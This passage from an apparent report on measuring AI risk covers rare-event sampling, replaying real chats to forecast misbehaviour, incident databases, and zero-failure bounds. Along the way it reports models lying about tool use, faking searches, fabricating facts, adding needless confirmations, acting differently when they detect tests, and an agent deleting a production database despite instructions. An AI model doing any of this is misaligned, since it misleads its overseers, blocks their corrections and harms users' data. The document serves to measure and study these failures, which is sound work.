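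Importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It helped most where the behaviour was rarest. But the comparison is weak for the smallest probabilities because it leaves out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

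The copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. If C's original agent sometimes deletes records because it misreads a date, and the less safe copy deletes them because it ignores its instructions, few of the copy's samples will contain the date error, so most estimates will be too low. The formula is still correct on average, but only because rare runs include the date error and give it a very large weight.

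Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and the estimated *p* often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%. A precise value of *p* for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when a thousand people make the same request in their own words.

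Angell and colleagues estimated *p* for 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries and used the results to forecast the rest. If a share *F* of the tested queries falls at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. When 1% of tested queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does is 63%. On a graph, the forecasts closely match the results for the held-out queries, but the paper gives no average error. The test may have been easy, since a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

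Unlike Jones and colleagues' line, this formula cannot extrapolate beyond the riskiest query in the test set. The two methods can be used together, with importance sampling supplying accurate values of *p* and the line extrapolating from them to more queries.

Importance sampling needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents its model through an online service cannot use it. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that the technique works by causing many failures during the test, which is dangerous if the failures are severe. C would therefore have to run the less safe agent on a disposable copy of its database.

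Work on smaller probabilities is at an early stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different sampling technique, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measure the readability of a small model's stories, not safety failures.

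### Replaying real conversations

In both sets of experiments, a benchmark or another model supplied the queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take them from real use. Their method, which OpenAI published in June 2026, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
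2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list of tracked categories.
4. Have a grading model check every answer against each category. The share that it marks is the forecast, which the team then freezes along with the grading instructions.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

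Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The sample excluded business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts are a fair test of accuracy, but they do not show what the team could have told a decision-maker before the release. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

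Across three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. In three of its six misses, the prompts had drawn no extremist content from either the old model or the new one, so the test predicted no change. When it did predict a change, it was right 7 times out of 10.

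The size of the errors varied more. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. Four categories for GPT-5.4 show the spread, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
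| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three.

Over all 20 categories, assuming that the old rate would continue did about as well as simulation. Simulation came closer in 11 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as support). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This advantage on larger changes is of limited use because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. An assessor could reasonably start from the old rate and investigate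 when simulation predicts a large change.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations matched real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and the team calculates that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the simulated answers came from different software than ChatGPT uses in production, and they have since fixed this problem. No later forecasts have yet shown how much the fix helps.

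Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. This simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls, and read-only network services. A separate judging model, which had to pick the real session out of a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the judging model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. C could do something similar by replaying last month's support requests against a backup of its database.

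Simulation cannot measure failures that rarely occur in the sampled traffic. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance, as importance sampling does for answers.

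### Using public conversations

Outside auditors rarely have a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which model had the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

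Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the check to five models and 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, because the real rates differed by up to 10,000 times. WildChat conversations also elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though they were more than a year older than the model.

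The forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories closest to agent work, which involve tools and longer tasks, as in the others. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contained little that resembled such work. An auditor of C's agent would learn little from WildChat and should ask C for a sample of real support requests.

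Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that common minor failures may dominate both scores. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is good evidence about rare, serious failures. The judge in the WildChat ranking was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's models.

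### When a model can recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the measured rate is too low:

measured rate = (1 − *w*) × *d* + *w* × *d*_test

Here *w* is the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, and *d*_test is the model's rate of dangerous actions in those cases. If C's agent recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in them, a true rate of 1 in 2,000 will be measured as 1 in 20,000. Running more tests of the same kind would make C more confident in the wrong figure. Tests could also overstate the rate if a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does things that it would not do for a customer.

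Conventional tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. These figures measure what the model can detect when asked, not what it notices while working.

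The model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing or grading it in 62% of cases in tests for scheming and 76% in tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. A monitoring model also judged that such reasoning influenced GPT-5.2's decisions far more in those tests than in real use. Its ratings do not show whether the influence made GPT-5.2 look safer or less safe.

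*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models resist being replaced, found that some models wrote in their reasoning that the scenario might be a trick. The paper warns that its measured rates may therefore be too low. A keyword search found such remarks in under 1% of outputs for all but three models, but it could not detect awareness that a model didn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

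Neither extrapolation nor importance sampling removes this bias. Extrapolation fits a line through the ten highest scores from the test, so if the model was cautious there, the whole forecast is too low. Importance sampling recovers the original model's probabilities for the given query, including any extra caution the query provokes because it looks like a test. Replaying real conversations reduces the bias, at least for chat, because the queries look less like a test. An agent could still suspect it is being tested if a simulated tool returns odd results.

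### Choosing a method

Representative traffic is the best source for estimating how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. C should replay a random sample of past requests with the new model, and a sample of 200,000 would give a good estimate of a rate near 1 in 2,000. A set of hard prompts cannot measure this frequency directly, because the failure rate on those prompts depends on how hard the test writer made them.

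Adversarial tests are better for severe failures that ordinary traffic seldom triggers. C could write thousands of requests to merge accounts with similar names, or hide instructions in a customer's message, and then use importance sampling or the tail method to estimate how often the agent fails on them. C then has to multiply that failure rate by the share of real requests that are of this kind to get their contribution to *d*. If the agent fails on 1 in 100 of them and they make up 1 in 10,000 real requests, they add 1 in a million to *d*. The frequency of deliberate attacks is harder to know and may rise once an attack works.

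Neither approach covers a trigger that is missing from its inputs. If C gives the agent a new permission, such as issuing refunds, replaying old conversations will not test it, and hard prompts will test it only if somebody thinks to write some that use it. C's assessor has to use the design analysis to find the new paths and write test requests for them before customers send real ones.

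## Turning incident reports into rates

Once C's agent is in use, its record of harm offers a second way to estimate the hazard. The assessor rearranges the incident equation:

hazard = *R* / (*N* × *r*)

Here *R* is the number of recorded incidents, *N* is the exposure and *r* is the reporting probability. Before calculating the rate, the assessor has to define what counts as an incident, remove duplicates, allow for late reports, find an exposure figure and estimate the reporting probability. The rate can't safely be compared with that of another period or system until these steps are done.

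Suppose C's complaints file for the year contains 14 reports of wrong deletions. Two are near misses, because the reviewer stopped the deletion, and four are duplicates, which leaves 8 incidents. If a fifth of the year's reports usually arrive after the year has ended, the number reported rises to 10. If customers report only half of all wrong deletions, there were about 20, or 1 in 500,000 requests, which matches the fault tree's estimate. Dividing the raw 14 by 10 million requests would have given 1 in 714,000, which is fairly close only because the duplicates and near misses partly offset the missing reports.

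### Definitions, counting units and duplicates

The main public sources differ in what one entry represents and how entries are added. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The Agent Incident Registry collects public reports about AI agents, including attacks on them and security flaws that researchers have found.

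| Source | What one entry represents | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm, with the reports about it | Anyone can submit a report; editors group reports into incidents |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about one incident or hazard | Software collects and sorts the news |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AI Incident Database entry with extra labels | Researchers relabel existing entries |
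| Loss of Control Observatory | A case with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour | Researchers search users' posts on X |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, attack campaign, security advisory or vulnerability | Researchers search 17 kinds of source and check each entry |

The MIT tracker contains only events from the AI Incident Database, so a rise in both counts is a single piece of evidence.

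*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487, 184 or 81 "agent incidents", depending on the definition. The search produced 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. A real party suffered a consequence in only 184 of these, and most of the others are vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers. Counting only generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted leaves 336 records, 81 of them with real harm. An attack campaign gets one record however many victims it has.

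The OECD monitor can combine even more events into a single entry. In August 2026, several outlets covered the observatory's finding of more than 300 incidents in July, and the monitor recorded that coverage as one entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

Annual totals vary for similar reasons. Published figures for the AI Incident Database in 2025 include 346 and 362, compared with 233 for 2024, so the year's growth was either 48% or 55%. Editors keep adding older incidents, which may explain the gap. The OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month, more than either of those annual totals. The number at the end of an AI Incident Database entry's web address isn't an annual total either, because it counts entries since the database began. Incident 1697, for example, was on the front page in September 2026.

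An assessor has to merge incident sources before counting across them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?* for the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, a hand-curated collection of AI incidents and controversies. They removed OECD entries that involved no harm or no AI contribution, merged duplicates, and treated a lawsuit over an earlier harm as part of the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them, so the total still depends heavily on how that monitor's software groups news reports.

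### Late reports

An incident may enter a database long after it happened. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median delay between the start of the harm and the record date was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days. Charting incidents by record date therefore puts many of them in the wrong year. Charting them by start date avoids this but makes the latest months look safer than they were, because reports of those incidents are still arriving.

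The usual correction, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, divides each recent month's count by the share of reports that have normally arrived by then. If a fifth of reports arrive within a month and last month has 3, the corrected figure is 15. One more report would make it 20, so corrected figures for the latest month are very noisy. The correction is also accurate only if delays stay the same. If a database's operators hire more editors and clear the backlog, dividing by the old share will make the new counts too high.

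### Finding an exposure figure

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure figures the field's most important unsolved measurement problem, because a doubling in reported harms may only reflect a doubling in use.

Where usage figures exist, they may not be the ones needed to calculate a rate. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers do not have to disclose.

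In health care, an incident rate can have several denominators. Suppose an AI system contributes to harm in 5 patients. If it was active during 10,000 patient stays, the rate is 1 per 2,000 stays. If clinicians responded to 40,000 of its recommendations, the rate is 1 per 8,000 of those recommendations. If it produced 2 million outputs, most of which nobody read, the rate is 1 per 400,000 outputs. All three rates are correct, but comparing one hospital's rate per stay with another's rate per output would be meaningless. C's assessor should count requests, because the fault tree's hazard is per request.

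Operators' logs are the best source of exposure figures, as in Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which a later section covers. Public sources often have no comparable figures.

The observatory's July figures show the difficulty. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues for collecting such reports because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use. But the paper dates from April, and the summer counts reached the public through the press. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June number. An anonymous repost, 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives a running total of 1,664 and a July count of 306, up 93.67%, which implies 158 incidents in June.

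If the posts were independent, chance would almost never produce a jump of that size. But the counts don't include any measure of use. If the hazard stayed constant, use multiplied by the reporting probability must have nearly doubled in a month. Use alone could nearly double in one month, perhaps after a popular release, but doubling every month for a year would multiply it about 4,000 times. Reporting can change faster, because one widely shared story may prompt many people to post their own. According to Eastern Eye, most of the reports came from software developers, and the true number is probably higher. The hazard may also have risen, but the July count is weak evidence of that. Dividing by the number of posts about the same AI tools would correct for how much people post about them, but not for people becoming more eager to post about failures.

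### Estimating the reporting probability

To estimate *r*, an assessor needs a second way of finding incidents that does not depend on the first. C could compare old backups with the live database and look for records that vanished without a request. Suppose this audit finds 10 wrong deletions, all old enough for any complaint to have arrived, and the complaints file contains 5 of them. The estimate of *r* is then one half, but with 10 audited incidents its 95% range runs from about 19% to 81%. If everything else in C's calculation is right, the year's total could be from 12 to 53.

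The audit must also be able to find events that customers miss. If both sources overlook deletions from dormant accounts, the estimate of *r* will be too high and the estimate of the hazard too low. Kumar and colleagues decline to use the overlap between their own sources this way. Those sources copy from one another and were not chosen at random, so the number of unpublished events cannot be estimated from the 115 duplicates.

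Companies' public statements are a poor second source. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether 1,901 of their incidents appeared in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors. The companies themselves had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. This is the chance that an incident already in a public database also appears in a filing. It is not *r*, because the 1,901 exclude incidents that no database contains.

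The study is more useful for showing how unevenly companies disclose. For half of the incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in the next filing. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. An assessor who relied on filings would conclude that AI rarely harms society, but the law only requires companies to disclose risks to investors. Private companies are missing, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

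Press-based databases are also biased towards large companies in English-speaking countries and towards harms that make good stories. A single publisher can affect the results too. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main group, and excluding those 75 raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

### Checking press reports against mandatory ones

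Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where a press-based incident record can be compared with a fuller one. Companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database.

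The database had 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and the state file had 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 were different Californian collisions, the database would have included fewer than one in ten of the reported collisions.

A low reporting probability would distort comparisons over time very little if it were constant, because the smaller series would still rise and fall with the larger one. But the monthly counts did not move together over their 85 months of overlap. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result, so a fixed reporting delay does not explain the mismatch.

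The press-based series missed a drop in collisions when one company withdrew its cars. Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state file fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Press coverage rose while the cars were off the road, and the average for all vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference was well within what chance could produce.

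From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. With a count of 39, random variation alone gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.3. The raw monthly counts were flat. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but this decline was not significant (*p* = 0.27). A constant rate would produce a trend at least that strong about a quarter of the time.

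Abraham and colleagues read the flat counts and falling rate as a sign that growth in driving, not rising danger, explains the incidents. The figures are also consistent with an unchanged rate. The numerator and denominator do not match either, because some of the incidents happened outside California and all of the miles were driven inside it. The full set of 75 also includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which are not crashes. Because of these mismatches, comparing the rate with the similar national figure for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, does little to show which is safer.

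### Phases and expert panels

Since most areas of AI lack an exposure figure, Abraham and colleagues propose a less demanding goal than a rate. Health agencies sort epidemics into phases when case counts are incomplete, and the paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
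3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate settles at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and minor because the controls work.

The definitions still refer to rates, but in practice the classification uses each month's incident level relative to the series average and the trend over three months. When Abraham and colleagues applied it separately to the press-based and the mandatory vehicle data, the results matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.062.

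That result is slightly less damning because the two classifications could not have agreed in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, which put them in the first phase, and the state data had no months in that phase. The classifications agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. Still, a method that labels most months "no evidenced occurrence" when cars are colliding every month is of little use to a regulator.

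The rules also work poorly on sparse data. The database averages about 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, so a month with a single incident is above average, and the two "rare" phases can never occur. Raising one threshold to half a standard deviation moves 26 of the 128 months in the full series from "unmitigated" to "mitigated".

The paper therefore recommends that expert panels decide on the phase, using the statistics as one input. An expert would know, for example, that a person supervises Tesla's driver-assistance system, and could leave out its incidents. From the remaining reports, Abraham and colleagues identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

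These are changes in how much the cars drove. Inferring risk from them requires assuming that developers rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents mostly follows the number of miles. That may be reasonable for self-driving cars, but it means assuming the quantity an assessor wants to measure. The paper also didn't test a panel of independent experts. Its authors did the reasoning themselves, already knowing the history, so how well such experts would agree is still unknown.

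### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake use

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, have no mandatory incident reports and no measure of exposure like mileage. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 from the AI Incident Database. As a stand-in for exposure, they added up the stars for eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools on GitHub, a software-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months. They also adjusted for public attention, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake".

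Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The paper links the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But its appendix connects Roop with a surge in 2023, which would be too late to cause the 2022 jump.

Stars are a weak measure of exposure. Someone can star a tool and never run it, or make a thousand videos without starring anything, and commercial deepfake services have no stars at all. Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months and still found a lasting rise starting around the same time, so the result does not depend on how quickly old stars lose weight. But every version relies on the same stars, so the repeated analyses cannot show that stars track use.

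From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period in the study. In a finer breakdown of the same series, the adjusted risk for those months is close to its historical average because the tools had gained so many stars. Either deepfakes became less harmful per use or stars grew faster than use. The paper does not establish which, so an assessor should not report the adjusted figure as a fall in the hazard.

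### What raw counts can establish

A count with no exposure figure can still prove that a harm is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. If that report is accurate, nobody assessing a database agent like C's can put the chance of such a deletion at zero. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm is possible, even when a hundred vague reports may not be. Kumar and colleagues require a supporting quotation for every record, but note that a quotation only shows that the source made the claim.

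Incident records can also reveal paths that are missing from a fault tree or a test set. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the agent to publish. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that an attacker's hidden instruction triggers every test, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database on its own. The number of records for a path is a poor measure of how often it occurs, so an assessor should add a missing path to the tree and measure its frequency separately.

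A verified count with no duplicates or false reports is a lower bound on the number of incidents. Dividing it by the maximum possible exposure gives a lower bound on the observed rate. C's 8 confirmed deletions in at most 10 million requests mean that the agent wrongly deleted records at least once per 1.25 million requests on average that year, regardless of how many deletions customers didn't report.

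## What a record with few or no incidents shows

C's complaints file contains wrong deletions, but suppose nobody has reported the agent wiping a whole table in a year of 10 million requests. Dividing zero incidents by 10 million requests gives a hazard of zero, and an assessor would be rash to accept that figure while the agent still has permission to wipe tables. A record with no incidents supports an upper bound on the rate, though the bound is often higher than people expect.

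### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a request ends in a wiped table. Assume that *p* is the same for every request and that requests do not affect one another. The chance of *n* requests in a row without a wipe is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

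When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* = ln 20 = 2.996. Rounding gives the rule of three:

95% upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who read about operations with no recorded complications, provided the number of operations, *n*, is above 30. At 30, the exact 95% upper bound is 9.5% and the rule's 3/*n* gives 10%, and the gap shrinks as *n* grows. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

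C's year without a table wipe gives an upper bound of 3 wipes in 10 million requests. At that rate, C would average three wipes a year and would still have none in 1 year in 20.

The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a run this long without incidents would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To calculate that chance, an assessor also needs a *prior*, the probabilities they gave to different rates before looking at the record.

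Adding upper bounds also overstates the total risk. Suppose C tests 10,000 requests for ten different kinds of failure and finds none. The bound for each kind is 3 in 10,000, and adding the ten gives 30 in 10,000. But no failure of any kind occurred, so the bound on the total is still 3 in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because combining several bounds produces a more pessimistic figure than the 5% level implies. An assessor who fills a fault tree with upper bounds will have the same problem at every step.

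### One or two incidents

The same reasoning works for a small positive count. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, use the binomial formula. With *k* incidents in *n* trials, the upper bound is the *p* at which *k* or fewer incidents would have only a 5% chance. When *n* is large and *p* is small, and *μ* stands for *np*, this becomes

e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2! + … + *μ*^*k*/*k*!) = 0.05

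For one incident, the solution is *μ* = 4.74. The table gives the bounds for several counts and a two-sided range that leaves 2.5% at each end. Dividing any of these figures by *n* gives a rate.

| Incidents | 95% upper bound | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 3.5 to 15.8 |

C's 8 confirmed wrong deletions in 10 million requests are therefore consistent with any rate from about 1 in 2.9 million to 1 in 630,000. This range does not account for wrong deletions that nobody reported.

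A first incident raises the upper bound by only about 60%. It changes the lower end of the range more, because it rules out a rate of zero and makes extremely low rates hard to believe.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

By January 1986, the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle. On the 25th flight, Challenger broke apart and its crew died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers had estimated the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers had estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

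Neither figure conflicts with 24 clean flights:

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 12 (a later NASA estimate) | 12% |
| 11.7% (the 95% upper bound) | 5% |

The two groups' figures differed by a factor of a thousand, yet the record was only 1.27 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers'. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally credible should have ended up giving management's a 56% probability. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to cast doubt on the engineers' figure at the 5% level. To support management's figure in the same way, it would have needed about 300,000, or one a day for 820 years.

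The loss of Challenger was much stronger evidence than all the successes before it. The record of all 25 flights is nearly 800 times as likely if the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also drew on the range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. He thought special care might bring the failure rate for such a rocket below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He objected to the habit of accepting a risk because earlier flights had survived it, and compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. The booster seals had shown damage on some of those flights, and the next section discusses the value of such warnings.

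Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's final risk model of the Shuttle to estimate the risk of earlier flights, and found that it had not fallen appreciably over the first 25. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces her estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. collectSPACE, a space news site, reported slightly higher figures from a similar NASA study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was about 7%.

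Analysts made these estimates in hindsight, knowing how both lost Shuttles had failed. But all the estimates are below 11.7%, so the clean record could not have ruled them out. Design analysis would not have shown the full danger either. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a detailed risk assessment just before the Challenger flight would have put the danger at about a fifth of its real level.

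The Shuttle programme's whole history also leaves a wide range for the risk of losing a flight. Jones counts 133 successful missions and two losses in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. That is about 1 loss in 68 flights. Even if the risk had stayed constant for 30 years, the 95% range would be from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

### How much clean use a strong claim needs

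By the rule of three, the number of clean requests needed to support a claim, *n*, is 3 divided by the target rate. Suppose C wants to show that its agent wipes a table less than once in ten years, which at the present volume is once in 100 million requests. C would need 300 million clean requests, or 30 years of use.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years, and longer if anyone died. Measuring a rate near the human one to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Measuring a lower rate that precisely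 would take even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on injuries.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that far. Its published mileage for five metropolitan areas totals 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The distance alone does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, because Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on tucson.com, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. With one death, the same claim requires about 435 million miles. Excluding that crash because the Waymo car was not at fault would be reasonable only if the human figure excluded such crashes too.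 Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics.

Waymo has a clearer result for a more common outcome, crashes with a serious injury or death. It reports 95% fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If Waymo's human benchmark is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99% after allowing for chance in a count of 3.

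Butler and Finelli argued in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993) that the failure rates expected of such software are too low to establish by testing. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate that many hours.

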